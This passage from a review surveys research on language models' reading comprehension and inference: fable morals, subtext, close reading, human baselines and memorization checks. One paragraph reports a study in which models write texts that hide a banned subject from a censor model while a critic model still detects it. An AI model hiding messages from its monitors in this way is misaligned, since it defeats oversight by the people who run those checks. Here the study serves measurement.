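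GPT-4o made a mistake on about 70% of the fables in this version. It contradicted itself in 21.4% of those mistakes, or about 15% of all fables. Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek R1 contradicted themselves in 16% and 18% of their mistakes, and DeepSeek V3 did so in about half. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had the highest score on the main test, contradicted itself in 38% of its mistakes, or about 31% of all fables.

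Mistral 7B almost never contradicted itself because it called nearly everything true, so a low contradiction rate is not necessarily a good sign. A model can also contradict itself without being confused, since someone who rejects a moral on its own might still choose it as the least bad of five.

An experiment by De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues also separates consistency from accuracy. They trained Gemma-4 4B by rewarding it for arguing well about moral dilemmas from classic novels, with the model itself judging the arguments. On a different test with ambiguous dilemmas, reversing the order of the options changed the model's verdict 14.3% of the time before training and 6.6% afterward. But its MORABLES score fell from 56.5% to 53.4%.

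### Edited fables and familiar ones

Models have probably seen many of these fables and their morals before. To make memory less useful, Marcuzzo and colleagues edited the fables and added wrong answers to match the edits. They swapped characters for similar ones, so that a mouse became a rat. They gave characters new traits borrowed from another fable, and offered that fable's moral as an option. They also put an empty remark such as "It is what it is" at the beginning or end, and added an option such as "Accept things as they are".

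| Edit | GPT-4o | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.0% | 73.6% |
| New characters | 82.2% | 72.1% |
| New traits | 81.0% | 72.5% |
| Remark at the beginning | 79.8% | 73.6% |
| Remark at the end | 80.0% | 68.9% |
| Remarks at both ends | 75.7% | 65.0% |
| Everything together | 71.7% | 63.1% |

The combined edits lowered GPT-4o's score by 12.3 points and Llama's by 10.5. Under these edits, GPT-4o chose one of the newly added options for 11.2% of the fables, so those options probably caused most of its drop. Swapping the characters had little effect, which suggests that models don't simply associate particular animals with particular morals.

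The researchers take the effect of the remarks as a sign that models rely on memory and on the first and last words of a text. However, fables often end with their moral, so a reader might reasonably take a maxim at the end as a hint. Without human scores on the edited fables, it is unclear how many of these errors people would also make.

Marcuzzo and colleagues consider memorization the main limitation of their benchmark. The edits only partly address it, and the researchers would prefer new stories that no model has seen. They warn that it will be hard to tell whether a newer model with a higher score infers morals better or has memorized more of them. GPT-4o may also have had an advantage because it wrote some of the distractors, but the researchers found no clear sign of one.

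### Morals in a model's own words

The people who checked the benchmark also rated morals that three models wrote, from 1 for no connection with the fable to 5 for a perfect summary of its message. GPT-4o averaged 3.83, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 3.76 and Llama 3.3 70B 3.66. The ratings varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 1.3 for each model. Llama was more than ten points behind the other two at choosing a moral but only slightly behind at writing one.

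Automatically comparing these morals with the answer key works poorly. The correlation between BERTScore and the human ratings was between 0.28 and 0.35, so the score accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in the ratings. One fable has the moral "Straws show how the wind blows", meaning that small details reveal larger truths. A model wrote that the way strangers treat you reflects how people close to you see you, which fits the plot but misses the general point. In another fable, an eagle carries off a rooster that is crowing over its victory. All three models wrote a version of "pride comes before a fall", but the raters tended to prefer longer versions, despite instructions to judge each moral separately.

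Wu and Piper also asked models to write morals, telling them to answer as a native speaker from the country in question. Raters preferred the morals by GPT-4o and Gemini to those people had written, and the two sets were close in meaning. But the models' morals varied much less between languages and drew on a narrower set of values. For a Korean novel, GPT-4o and Gemini wrote about sacrifice in several languages, while a German and a Dutch reader both wrote about fate. Wu and Piper had discarded about 12% of the human morals because they looked like a model's work, which could have exaggerated the difference, but they report that including those morals did not change the results. Such models would do well on a test with one right answer per story, and less well on one scored against the whole range of human answers.

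### Stories that only their authors had read

An older study, *Reading Subtext* (Subbiah, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), avoids the problem of memorized stories by using 25 short stories that had never appeared online. GPT-4, Claude 2.1 and Llama 2 70B summarized the stories with "some analysis". The nine experienced writers who supplied the stories then rated the summaries of their own work, which made them unusually well-informed judges. For analysis, the top mark of 4 meant that a summary touched on themes, feelings or interpretations that the writer had hoped to communicate.

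GPT-4 earned the top mark for 56% of the stories, Claude for 43% and Llama for 20%. One writer said that a summary contained analysis "that even I—the writer—hadn't done". But the writers also marked errors, and even the summaries with top marks contained on average more than one claim about the story's meaning that the text did not support. Across all summaries, the writers marked 104 such claims, the same as the number of factual errors about characters, events and settings combined. Llama made 70 of the unsupported claims.

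Many errors came from missing what a story only hinted at. In one story, the narrator says on a mountain summit that the cold settled into him, which implies that he dies there, but a summary reported that he decided to stay. Unreliable narrators, whose account the reader is not supposed to believe, lowered the average scores of all three models. One such narrator claims to want a "small, normal life" and says that a woman he has met is just like him. GPT-4 repeated this as fact, reporting that the two share a desire for a simple life.

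Models were also poor at rating analysis. Claude gave 85% of the summaries the top mark, while the writers gave it to 39%. Claude's ratings had almost no correlation with the writers' (0.02), and GPT-4's had a correlation of 0.21.

All three models are long out of date, and 25 stories are a small sample. The method is still useful because it tests whether a reader found the theme the author intended, which avoids having to decide which theme is correct. But a good interpretation the author never thought of may lose marks, although at least one writer was glad to see one.

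### Interpretation as coursework

*KRISTEVA* (Sui, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2025) tests close reading, the detailed analysis of how a passage's language creates its meaning. Its answers come from students instead of authors. Sui and colleagues argue that one literary interpretation can be more reasonable than another but never simply correct, so each question asks for the most reasonable of several options.

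KRISTEVA draws on 49 exam essays from an introductory literature course, all with grades of at least 80%. GPT-4o extracted the students' observations, and the course instructor checked that three less reasonable alternatives could be written for each answer. o1-preview wrote these distractors for most of the questions. The benchmark has 1,331 questions of 11 types, which follow the steps of a close reading. The first ones ask the model to find a stylistic device, such as a metaphor, and the next ask about its purpose and its effect on the reader. Later ones ask about the historical or cultural background and how it relates to the device. No question asks for the theme directly, but students learn to argue for a theme through these steps.

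The 19 models scored between 49.7% and 69.7%, against a chance level of about 25%. Three doctoral students in the humanities answered a small part of the test:

| Task | Best model | Best of three people | Average of the people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the device | 49.3% | 66.7% | 57.1% |
| Explain its purpose | 67.5% | 71.4% | 60.7% |
| Explain its effect | 75.6% | 71.4% | 58.5% |
| Match devices to background | 47.0% | 71.4% | 52.8% |
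| Explain the connection | 91.0% | 100% | 78.2% |
| All 11 tasks | 69.7% | 74.7% | 65.6% |

Sui and colleagues emphasize that people beat the best model on 10 of the 11 tasks, a result that holds only for the best of the three people on each task. The three people's average score was higher than the best model's on three tasks, equal on one and lower on seven. Neither comparison is quite fair, because the best of 19 models also benefits from luck, and some human scores are based on so few questions that they came out as 0% or 100%.

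The researchers think their human baseline is too low. Two of the three readers had trouble getting used to the multiple-choice format, which is very different from how critics work, and distractors written by a model may be easier for other models to reject. The readers also agreed only moderately, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.52 to 0.64. Agreement was lower between departments than within one, so the test may partly measure a particular academic training.

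### Conveying a hidden meaning

A reader who can find implied meaning in a text should have some idea of how to create it. *Beneath the Surface* (Ahuja, Li and Lampinen, 2026) tested models on both skills in four settings. One resembles the board game Dixit, in which a player gives a clue to a picture and scores only if some but not all of the other players guess which picture it is. Models' clues were usually too literal. For a picture of a many-headed dragon, GPT-5 gave the clue "Too many heads of department". Everybody guessed the picture from 59% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's clues and about 75% of GPT-5's.

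When two players knew they had read the same stories, the stronger models could allude to those stories, which reduced the share of overly obvious clues by 30% to 50%. But the models rarely worked out that they had read the same stories unless the researchers told them.

To test reading, Ahuja and colleagues had a model write allegories of 27 historical events without naming the events, people or places. Other models then interpreted them in one of three roles. Only the historian had instructions to look for historical connections. In some conditions, the models also saw a made-up author's name that suggested where the event took place. The table shows how often they identified the event:

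| Role | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literary critic | 62% | 45% | 26% |
| Critic, with author's name | 70% | 49% | 34% |
| Deep reader | 45% | 45% | 26% |
| Deep reader, with author's name | 57% | 51% | 32% |
| Historian | 93% | 65% | 63% |
| Historian, with author's name | 96% | 69% | 72% |

As with the story about Mark and his dog, the models could often make an inference when prompted that they didn't make on their own. Missing the historical event doesn't necessarily mean misreading the story, though, since a story can have a good theme that has nothing to do with history. The study also didn't test people, so we don't know how many of them would have recognized the events.

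In the hardest setting, an author model has to write about a banned subject, such as democracy, so that a critic notices it but a censor sees only praise for the regime. Gemini 2.5 Pro played both the critic and the censor. In games of up to ten stories, GPT-5 succeeded 2.2 times on average, Claude Sonnet 4.5 1.3 times and Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.85 times. When GPT-5 succeeded, it had stopped writing stories and was writing texts such as neutral manuals, which the critic took for parodies of state policy. For comparison, the researchers also had Gemini write only praise, and the critic still detected the banned subject in an average of 0.7 stories per game.

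## How do models compare with human readers?

Most of the human baselines so far came from a few people recruited to check a benchmark, such as the two readers who answered the questions about Mark and his dog. Several teams have instead run studies mainly to compare people with models. Some conclude that models read far better than students, others that models fail to understand simple sentences. Much of the difference comes from how the researchers tested the people.

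### Stories that almost everyone understands

Shultz, Wise and Nobandegani (2024), in *Text Understanding in GPT-4 vs Humans*, gave GPT-4 the Discourse Comprehension Test, which clinicians use with patients whose brain damage may affect their understanding of stories. The stories are slightly humorous, about 200 words long and easy enough for fifth or sixth graders. Each comes with eight yes/no questions, two for every combination of stated or implied information and main idea or detail. In one story, several women hold a garage sale, and a man in an old truck asks for a lumpy mattress that they are about to throw out. His "no-good father-in-law" is coming to visit, he explains, and he doesn't want him to get too comfortable. Four of the questions are:

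| | Main idea | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| Stated | Was the mattress in terrible condition? (Yes) | Did the women put up a sign at a shopping center? (Yes) |
| Implied | Was the man fond of his father-in-law? (No) | Was it cold the day of the garage sale? (No) |

The human baseline comes from 40 adults without brain damage who took the test for a 1995 study. GPT-4 answered the questions on 11 stories in March 2024. It never gave a wrong yes or no, but on 6 of the 88 questions it said something like "not specified". Shultz and colleagues counted these hedged answers as half right, and then in a second analysis as wrong:

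| Questions | People | GPT-4, hedges half right | GPT-4, hedges wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 93.1% | 96.6% | 93.2% |
| Stated | 96.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Implied | 90.5% | 93.2% | 86.4% |

The researchers don't report the last figure, but it follows from their data because all six hedges were responses to implied questions. GPT-4's small lead on inference therefore depends on giving it credit for not answering. With only 44 implied questions, none of these differences is reliable.

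Shultz and colleagues see GPT-4's comments on its answers as further evidence of understanding, but one comment suggests a lack of it. Asked whether it was cold on the day of the sale, GPT-4 correctly answered no, then added that the story gave no information about the temperature. It got the mark even though it had apparently not inferred the weather from the women drinking iced tea in the shade.

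A test has a ceiling effect when nearly every reader gets nearly every question right, so it can't separate good readers from better ones. People averaged 93.1%, so GPT-4 could have beaten them by at most 6.9 percentage points. Under the study's statistical test, it would have needed at least 87 of 88 answers right to score significantly higher. Someone who can barely follow the passages and a literary critic would also get similar scores. GPT-4 could tie with the average person here and still be much better, or somewhat worse, at reading harder texts.

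### Admission tests

To avoid the ceiling effect, Shultz and colleagues turned to three American admission tests. They used percentiles that OpenAI had published for GPT-4 after removing any questions it found in the training data. GPT-4 reached the 93rd percentile on the reading and writing part of the SAT (college), the 99th on the verbal part of the GRE (graduate school), and the 97th on the LSAT (law school).

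GPT-4 scored far above the typical applicant. Its reported advantage was roughly 2:1 on the percentile scale, but this doesn't mean that it understood twice as much. A percentile is the percentage of test takers who scored lower, and in the crowded middle of the scale a few more right answers can raise a student's percentile a lot. The three scores also cover parts of the exams that don't test reading comprehension.

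Shultz and colleagues conclude that people match GPT-4 on simple text and fall behind it on difficult text. However, the people tested on the simple stories were adults listening to a speaker, while those tested on the difficult text were students taking timed exams.

The researchers also had GPT-4 answer 14 questions from an LSAT practice test and justify its answers. One passage describes the economist Peter Garber's argument that high prices for rare tulip bulbs in the seventeenth century made sense because one bulb could produce millions of descendants. GPT-4 had to pick the case most like paying a high price for such a bulb and later selling bulbs of the same variety cheaply. It chose a publisher who pays a fortune for a novel and sells affordable copies, and explained that the copies correspond to the bulb's descendants. A less careful reader might have chosen the art dealer who sells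 a painting at a loss after it goes out of fashion, since the painting's price also falls.

GPT-4 got all 14 questions right. This is good evidence that it can draw difficult inferences, but a reader who gets 81% of such questions right would still have a 5% chance of getting all 14 right. The practice test and its explanations were available online, so GPT-4 may have seen them.

### Eighty-two runs of one model

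Zhou and colleagues tested ChatGPT in 2023, in versions based on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, against 114 Chinese high school students. The students were about 17, had studied English for at least six years and knew roughly 4,150 English words. They read in English, and after the researchers discarded incomplete questionnaires, 82 to 87 remained for each test. The researchers then ran each model as many times as there were questionnaires. The percentages of right answers include two of the five causal questions:

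| Questions | Students | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense, local culture (13 questions) | 86.8% | 62.0% | 66.6% |
| Commonsense, daily life (15 questions) | 67.7% | 75.2% | 93.3% |
| Causal: what made the bumping noise? | 81.7% | 2.4% | 0% |
| Causal: why must Marie not look back? | 96.3% | 29.3% | 100% |

The models and the students each did best on questions that drew on what they already knew. In one culture question, the scientist Yuan Longping is due to give a speech at the school in 2023, and the reader has to know that he died in 2021. Others concern the customs of Fuzhou, a city near the students' homes. The daily-life questions came from practice exams in English. In one, the reader chooses what a child "began to" do at the age of one from sing, cry, say and talk. A student who gets this wrong may simply not know how English speakers use "say".

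The emotion test had 24 short stories, each ending with a blank for the character's feeling. GPT-4 did better than the students on positive emotions and worse on negative ones. The answer key accepted only one word and its closest synonyms, so a reasonable answer could be marked wrong. For example, GPT-4 wrote "betrayed" in all 82 runs for a story whose key was "angry", and GPT-3.5 wrote "ecstatic" in 78 runs where the key was "happy".

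All the causal questions concerned one horror story. George leaves Marie in a car under a huge tree while a murderer who hangs his victims is on the loose. She hears noises on the roof, and when the police arrive they tell her not to look back. The reader should infer that George is hanging above the car and that his legs are hitting it. Most students inferred this, but GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 usually did not. The researchers then told both models to identify the plot, key details and central characters before revising their answers. GPT-4 corrected all five answers, while GPT-3.5 still attributed the noises to branches.

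Five questions about one story cannot show that people are better at causal inference in general. At least two of them depend on the same clue, the murderer's method, so a model that overlooks it gets both wrong. With a different story, models might have outscored the students.

Repeating the test 82 times doesn't help much either. It shows precisely how one model answers one question, but 82 runs of a model are not comparable to 82 students. If *n* answers have an average correlation *ρ* with one another, they carry about as much information as this number of independent answers:

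*n*ₑ = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

If the answers from 82 runs of a model have a correlation of 0.9, they provide only as much information as about 1.1 independent answers. The same problem affects a finding about vocabulary. The students used an average of 25 different words for each story's emotion and the models about 7, which Zhou and colleagues take as a sign that people sense subtler feelings. But the models may have used fewer words because each one answered the same question 82 times, and a single student who did that would probably repeat herself too.

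### A dispute about rereading

Dentella, Günther and colleagues (2023), in *Testing AI on language comprehension tasks reveals insensitivity to underlying meaning*, asked seven models and 400 people 40 short questions about simple sentences. One question gave the sentence "John deceived Mary and Lucy was deceived by Mary" and asked whether Mary deceived Lucy. The models as a group did no better than chance, and the best of them, GPT-4, got 83% right. People got about 90% right, and 51 of the 400 made no mistakes. People also rarely changed their answers when a question was repeated, while the models often did.

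The researchers concluded that the models lacked a real understanding of language. Some of the errors were odd. When a prompt stated that John read to himself, Anthony and Franck, Google's Gemini answered that it was impossible to tell whether anyone had read to Franck, partly because the prompt didn't specify what John was reading.

The questions require little inference, and on some of them making an inference leads to the wrong answer. For example, one question gives the sentence "Steve hugged Molly and Donna was kissed by Molly" and asks whether Molly was kissed. The correct answer is no, though many readers would suppose that Donna kissed her back. According to a later count, 40% of the questions concern kissing, hugging or greeting.

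That count comes from a reply, Goldberg, Rakshit and colleagues (2025), in *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements as well as humans*. The same team published a revised version, Rakshit, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A Suite of LMs Comprehend Puzzle Statements as Well or Better*. In the original experiment, people saw the sentences and the question on the same screen, so they could look back. The team gave the same items to 120 new people, half of whom saw the question only after the sentences had disappeared:

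| Reader | Right answers |
|---|---|
| People, original study, could reread | 90% |
| People, new study, could reread | 85.2% |
| People, new study, could not reread | 73.0% |
| Falcon 180B | 76% |
| GPT-4, one-word answers | 81% |
| o1-mini and GPT-5 | 100% |

In the original study, people who could reread the text outperformed every model, but those who couldn't did worse than Falcon and GPT-4. OpenAI's o1-mini and GPT-5 outperformed both groups, so rereading affects whether people do better than a model only for the older models.

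Rakshit and colleagues consider the version without rereading the better test of natural comprehension, because people usually hear or read a sentence once and go back only when they haven't understood it. They acknowledge that the models can access the whole text as they answer. Their argument suits conversation better than reading, where the page normally stays in front of the reader. Letting people reread seems the fairer comparison with a model, though the version without rereading shows what people absorb the first time.

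Rakshit and colleagues also disagree with Dentella and colleagues about why the first group of people did better than the second (90% against 85.2%). They attribute the gap to two very easy attention checks, which they say the original score included, but Dentella and colleagues say in their methods that they left the checks out. Even if the checks had been included, they could not explain the gap. If they made up 5% of the questions and everybody got them right, they would raise 85.2% only to 85.9%. The original participants answered each question three times, which may have given them useful practice.

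The models' marks were also open to question. For the reply, 350 people judged the 840 answers that the models had written without a word limit. At least 80% of the judges disagreed with the original mark on 191 answers that had counted as wrong and 54 that had counted as right. Correcting both would raise the models' average by about 16 points. One of the answers marked wrong said that Andrew "was laughed at by Molly", as the text did. On another 38% of the answers, the judges did not reach 80% agreement either way, which makes it hard to call the questions simple.

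### Meanings that people add

Two members of the original team worked on a newer, more carefully designed study. In *Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models*, Morosi, Pantelidou and colleagues (2026) gave the same questions to 25 models and 313 people in Catalan, English, Italian and Spanish, counting each model as one participant. The questions were about sentences with "if". For example, if Mary says, "If Paul mows the lawn, he will get 50€", and Paul hasn't mowed it, most people infer that he didn't get the money. But if she says, "If John is hungry, there is pizza in the oven", the pizza is presumably there even when John isn't hungry.

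In formal logic, neither inference follows. "If *p*, then *q*" is false only when *p* is true and *q* is false, so when *p* is false the sentence says nothing about *q*. People and models did equally well on control questions in which *p* was true. When *p* was false, the models fell well behind, though they varied a great deal:

| Reader | Lawn type (expected answer: no) | Pizza type (expected answer: yes) |
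|---|---|---|
| People | 88% | 57% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 97.2% | 16.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11.1% | 2.8% |
| Falcon 7B | 5.6% | 47.2% |

Twelve models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, kept to formal logic. Gemini missed nearly all the questions of both types, presumably because it answered most of them by saying that the sentence didn't give enough information. Llama and seven other models treated every "if" as "only if". That reading is right for the lawn sentence but wrong for the pizza sentence, where it implies that there is no pizza when John isn't hungry.

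Morosi and colleagues conclude that the models handle literal meaning well but not the meanings people add to it. There is strong evidence that the models differ from people, but it is less clear that this is a failure. The question begins "Based on what Mary says", and a careful reader could reply that Paul might have earned the money some other way. People's own answers to the pizza questions also differed from the expected answer 43% of the time. The researchers tested the models in late 2025, and nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with a model released in 2026.

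De Santis, Bonetti and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Human and Large Language Model Interpretation of Implicit Information*, avoided fixed questions. They gave Mistral Large 2 and GPT-4o mini 30 short passages, half describing social situations and half taken from a test of cause and effect. The models listed everything each passage stated or implied as simple statements, such as "Mara expected a guest", then reviewed the implied ones and discarded any that seemed unsupported. People checked the lists, flagged statements to remove and added what was missing:

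| Per passage | Social, Mistral | Social, GPT-4o mini | Cause and effect, Mistral | Cause and effect, GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statements by the model (median) | 9 | 6 | 12 | 5 |
| Share that people removed | 3.3% | 4.8% | 14.1% | 5.8% |
| Statements that people added (median) | 13 | 16 | 16 | 6 |

People accepted most of the models' inferences but added more than the models had listed. The additions were often about what must have happened before an event, what would follow it, or what a person was like. At most an eighth of them matched an inference that the model had generated and discarded, so the models had never generated most of them.

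The students' additions probably exaggerate the gap, because they appear to pool everyone's suggestions. On average, about 34 students saw each list for the social passages, so one model's list was compared with the combined ideas of a whole group. The study doesn't show how many inferences a single person would have listed.

The models were also more cautious than people. Mistral rejected 22.5% of the candidate statements about social situations as wrong, while a majority of people rejected only 7.0%. When asked which of two events came first, the models often replied that there was no clear relation, which people rarely did. GPT-4's hedging on the Discourse Comprehension Test looks similar. Models are not always this cautious. In Shore and colleagues' study of ambiguous pronouns, they usually picked a referent unless the prompt mentioned ambiguity.

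On the cause-and-effect passages, people were stricter and the gap mostly closed. The researchers suggest this is because these passages are shorter and support fewer inferences. But university students judged the social passages and paid online workers judged the others, so the difference could also come from who was judging.

### What makes a human baseline fair

In most of these studies, the people and the models did not take quite the same test:

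| Test | Conditions for people | Conditions for models |
|---|---|---|
| Discourse Comprehension Test | Heard each story, had five seconds per answer | Had the full text |
| Zhou and colleagues' causal questions | Read in a second language, had 15 minutes and one attempt | Had a second attempt with detailed instructions |
| Dentella and colleagues' sentences | Could reread, answered each question three times | Had the full text, answered each question three times |
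| The same sentences in the reply | Half could not reread | Had the full text |
| Morosi and colleagues' "if" sentences | Had the same prompts, but researchers excluded 51 people | Had the same prompts, with no exclusions |

Which people a model should be compared with depends on the claim. Zhou and colleagues refer to "human readers" in their conclusions, but their results support a claim only about teenagers learning English. A claim about experts requires testing experts, and people's scores on CharToM-QA depended heavily on whether they had read the novels. Scores also vary within a group, so "human level" is not a single number. GPT-4 came close to the average person on Dentella and colleagues' sentences, but one person in eight made no mistakes.

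In the reply's experiment, people scored 12 points higher when they could reread the text, a larger gap than the one between GPT-4 and either group of people. Some of the errors people made on the garage-sale story and others like it were therefore probably lapses of memory. Haste can also cause errors. Half of Dentella and colleagues' participants finished about 60 questions in under 13.4 minutes, or roughly 13 seconds each. Unlike models, people get tired and may hurry to collect a payment, so a baseline from hurried participants may understate how well people can read.

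Giving models and human readers identical instructions is difficult. GPT-4 scored 0% on the question about the bumping noise, then answered it correctly after Zhou and colleagues told it how to analyze the story. The students who missed the question might also have improved with that help. The marking rules have to match too, but Morosi and colleagues sorted people's answers into true, false and undetermined, and the models' answers only into true and false.

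Researchers usually remove careless participants from a human baseline, which is reasonable when the aim is to measure comprehension. Morosi and colleagues excluded anyone who got more than three of nine filler questions wrong. But they kept DistilBERT, a small model that answers by copying text from the passage, even though it got none of the test questions right. If people have to pass a check to be included, models should too.

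## Do models answer from the passage or from what they already know?

To explain why Mara put the plate back, a reader has to know that ten is late for dinner. The story doesn't include this fact, and a test that supplied it would no longer test knowledge-based inference. But a model can also use knowledge instead of reading the passage. If a question mentions a dinner guest who never came and asks how the host feels, a model could earn full marks by answering "hurt" without seeing the story, because most hosts would be. With a famous story, it could earn full marks by repeating an interpretation from its training data.

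To test whether a model is answering from the passage, researchers may remove the passage or the question, scramble the text, show only the answer options, or edit the passage so that a different answer becomes right. If the model still gets a question right without the information an inference depends on, the question didn't require that inference.

### Removing the passage or the question

Kaushik and Lipton (2018), in *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, made two altered copies of each of five datasets. In one copy, every passage came with a random question, so only the passage could help. In the other, the questions were real but the passages were random. If a model had to pick its answer out of the passage, the researchers scattered the possible answers among random words. The table shows some of the results for models of that time:

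| Dataset | Question and passage | Question only | Passage only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children's books, missing name | 74.9% | 50.6% | 40.8% |
| Children's books, missing verb | 52.5% | 55.7% | 36.0% |
| Who-did-What (news), missing name | 67.0% | 41.8% | 52.2% |
| CNN (news), missing name | 77.8% | 25.6% | 38.3% |
| SQuAD (Wikipedia), short phrase (F1) | 79.1 | 4.0 | 14.8 |

The children's book items give 20 sentences from a book and ask for the missing word in the next one, with ten options. When the word was a verb, the model did slightly better without the story, presumably because the rest of the sentence often narrows down the verb. On missing names, one model scored about the same with only the last of the 20 sentences (22.8%) as with all of them (22.6%). The CNN dataset replaces people's names with codes, so knowing who was in the news didn't help.

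A high score without the passage shows that the questions can be answered without it, but not that a model ignored the passage when it had one. If models score low without the passage, the questions may still require no inference. Models scored very low on SQuAD without the passage, for example, but its answers are phrases copied from the text.

Newer models can still get much of their score without reading the passage. Da Silva and Eicher (2026), in *Measuring the Cross-Lingual Comprehension Gap*, asked GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.6 Flash, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro 36 questions that called for inference or interpretation of published articles. Without the article, the models averaged 0.285 on a word-overlap scale from 0 to 1. With it, they averaged 0.147 higher, so they could get about two thirds of their score without reading it. When the article was in Fon, a West African language with little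 text online, they gained only 0.006.

The sample is small, and the researchers used different instructions for the two conditions. Word overlap also gives some credit for words that almost any answer would contain, so a score of 0.285 doesn't mean the models knew 28.5% of the answers.

A small gain from the passage doesn't necessarily mean poor reading either. Suppose a model knows a fraction *k* of the answers in advance and can work out a fraction *r* of the others by reading. Then:

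- score without the passage = *k*
- score with the passage = *k* + (1 − *k*)*r*
- gain = (1 − *k*)*r*

Two models that read equally well might each use the passage to answer 80% of the questions they couldn't answer without it. The one that already knew half the answers would gain 40 percentage points in accuracy, and the one that knew a tenth would gain 72. *NanoKnow* (2026) found a similar pattern in small models whose training data is known. Supplying a passage multiplied the smallest model's accuracy on SQuAD by 4.4 and the largest one's by 2.6. Even with a passage, every model did better on questions whose answers appeared in its training data, although those questions may have been about better-known things.

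People can guess some answers too, so a model's score without the passage should be compared with a human baseline. *Automatic Generation and Evaluation of Reading Comprehension Test Items* (2024) compares people and GPT-4 on questions answered with and without the text. GPT-4 did better in both conditions, so an item that a model can guess may still be a fair test for people.

Researchers can also remove the knowledge from the model instead of from the test. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) describes small models trained on text with identifying details anonymized. With no passage, one ordinary model answered 33.4% of SQuAD questions correctly, and its counterpart trained on anonymized text answered 1.8%. Anonymizing people and places probably leaves a model with general knowledge, such as when people eat dinner, the kind Mara's story requires. The method is therefore promising for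 inference tests, but these models are far smaller than the ones people use.

### Scrambling and stripping the text

Sugawara, Stenetorp and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Benchmarking Capacity of Machine Reading Comprehension Datasets*, kept the passage but damaged it in ways that should matter to a reader. They listed twelve skills, such as following word order, resolving pronouns and understanding causes, and designed a change to the text that removes what each skill works on. They then tested BERT on ten datasets. These are its scores on two multiple-choice sets, RACE, which comes from English exams, and MCTest, which consists of short children's stories:

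| Change to the passage | RACE | MCTest |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.8% | 87.8% |
| "Because" and other causal words dropped | 68.2% | 87.5% |
| Pronouns dropped | 68.3% | 86.6% |
| Sentences in random order | 66.8% | 82.5% |
| Words shuffled within each sentence | 59.7% | 70.6% |
| All words shuffled | 51.7% | 47.2% |

Chance level is 25%. Across all ten datasets, BERT kept on average 95.4% of its original score when the sentences were shuffled and 78.5% when the words within each sentence were shuffled.

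One RACE question asks what the passage tells us about Chris Ulmer, a teacher who begins class by calling up each student for praise and a high five. BERT chose the right answer, that he praises his students one by one, even with every word shuffled. The shuffled text still contained "admiration", "individually" and "student", and the wrong options were less related to those words. Of 20 RACE questions that BERT had answered correctly from the normal text, annotators thought 30% were still solvable with all the words shuffled, but BERT got 75% right.

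If any model can answer a question from the damaged text, the question doesn't require the skill that the damage was meant to block. A model's failure doesn't prove that the question does require that skill, because another model might still find a way to answer it. Sugawara and colleagues also say nothing about the questions that BERT got wrong from the normal text, which may be the ones that require real inference.

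The small effect of dropping "because" is easy to misread, since a reader who still answers correctly may have inferred the cause. For example, removing the word from "She put the plate back because he hadn't come" leaves the cause implicit. The researchers checked 40 questions for this kind of reconstruction. Annotators could often guess missing function words but never needed the guessed words to answer.

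All of these figures are for BERT, a model from 2018. A current model might do better on scrambled text for a different reason, because it can reconstruct the original sentences. Anyone who knows English can unscramble "Table the two Mara for set" without much trouble. A high score from a current model would therefore be weaker evidence about a dataset than BERT's was.

### Showing only the answers

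Schwartz, Sap and colleagues (*The Effect of Different Writing Tasks on Linguistic Style*, 2017) built a system that answered 72.4% of Story Cloze items correctly without using the stories. The best system that did use them scored about two points higher. Story Cloze had seemed well protected against guessing, because the same person wrote both endings to each story and checkers approved every item.

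Schwartz and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the endings in the development set, using each ending's length, short word sequences and four-letter sequences. Right endings were slightly longer (8.75 words against 8.47) and had more pronouns and exclamation marks. Wrong endings used more negative words, such as "hates". The checkers had judged whether the stories made sense, so they had no reason to notice a difference in style. The researchers concluded that people write differently when they deliberately write something that doesn't fit.

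They also tried to isolate what the story contributes. A language model prefers common phrases whatever the story says, so they divided an ending's probability after the story by its probability alone:

score(ending) = P(ending | story) / P(ending)

Choosing the ending with the higher P(ending | story) was right 55% of the time, and choosing by the ratio P(ending | story) / P(ending) raised this to 67.7%. *ConSens* (Vankov, Ivanov and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar comparison for written answers. It measures how surprising a model's answer is with and without the passage, and treats the difference as a sign of how much the answer depends on the passage.

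A program can do well on Story Cloze from the endings alone, but this result doesn't show how any other system got its score. GPT-3, which later scored higher, had seen only a few solved examples in its prompt, while the classifier had learned from 3,366 endings, so GPT-3 had much less opportunity to learn the cue from the test itself.

Exam questions can have the same weakness. *STARC* (2020) reports that RoBERTa, a 2019 model, answered 40.0% of RACE questions correctly from the options alone. On OneStopQA, a dataset with more carefully structured options, it still answered 34.7% correctly.

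Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, repeated the check with twelve newer models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. All of them scored well above chance on three knowledge tests when they saw only the options. GPT-5 got 55.7% on ARC, a set of school science questions, where guessing would give about 25%. The researchers then read 180 explanations that three of the models wrote for ARC. Sometimes a model picked the odd one out. Given a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle, Gemini chose the engine because it was the only thing not found in a kitchen. The hidden question was about a reaction that gives off heat, and when the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, Gemini got it wrong.

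More often, the models recalled facts about the options, ruled out false statements or guessed the missing question. When a model guessed a question in its explanation, the guess matched the real question 83% of the time if the model's answer was right and 9% of the time if it was wrong. Balepur and colleagues argue that answering correctly from the options alone is therefore not always a flaw, since some of these strategies use the knowledge the test is meant to measure. The explanations may not fully reflect how the models chose their answers, though they passed several consistency checks.

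Their argument holds better for science exams than for reading tests. A student needs some knowledge of science to work out from four options that the question must be about heat. But a model can work out from four options that the story must be about a missing guest by knowing what stories are usually about, without understanding this one. GPT-4o did something similar when it told real morals from their opposites without seeing the fables.

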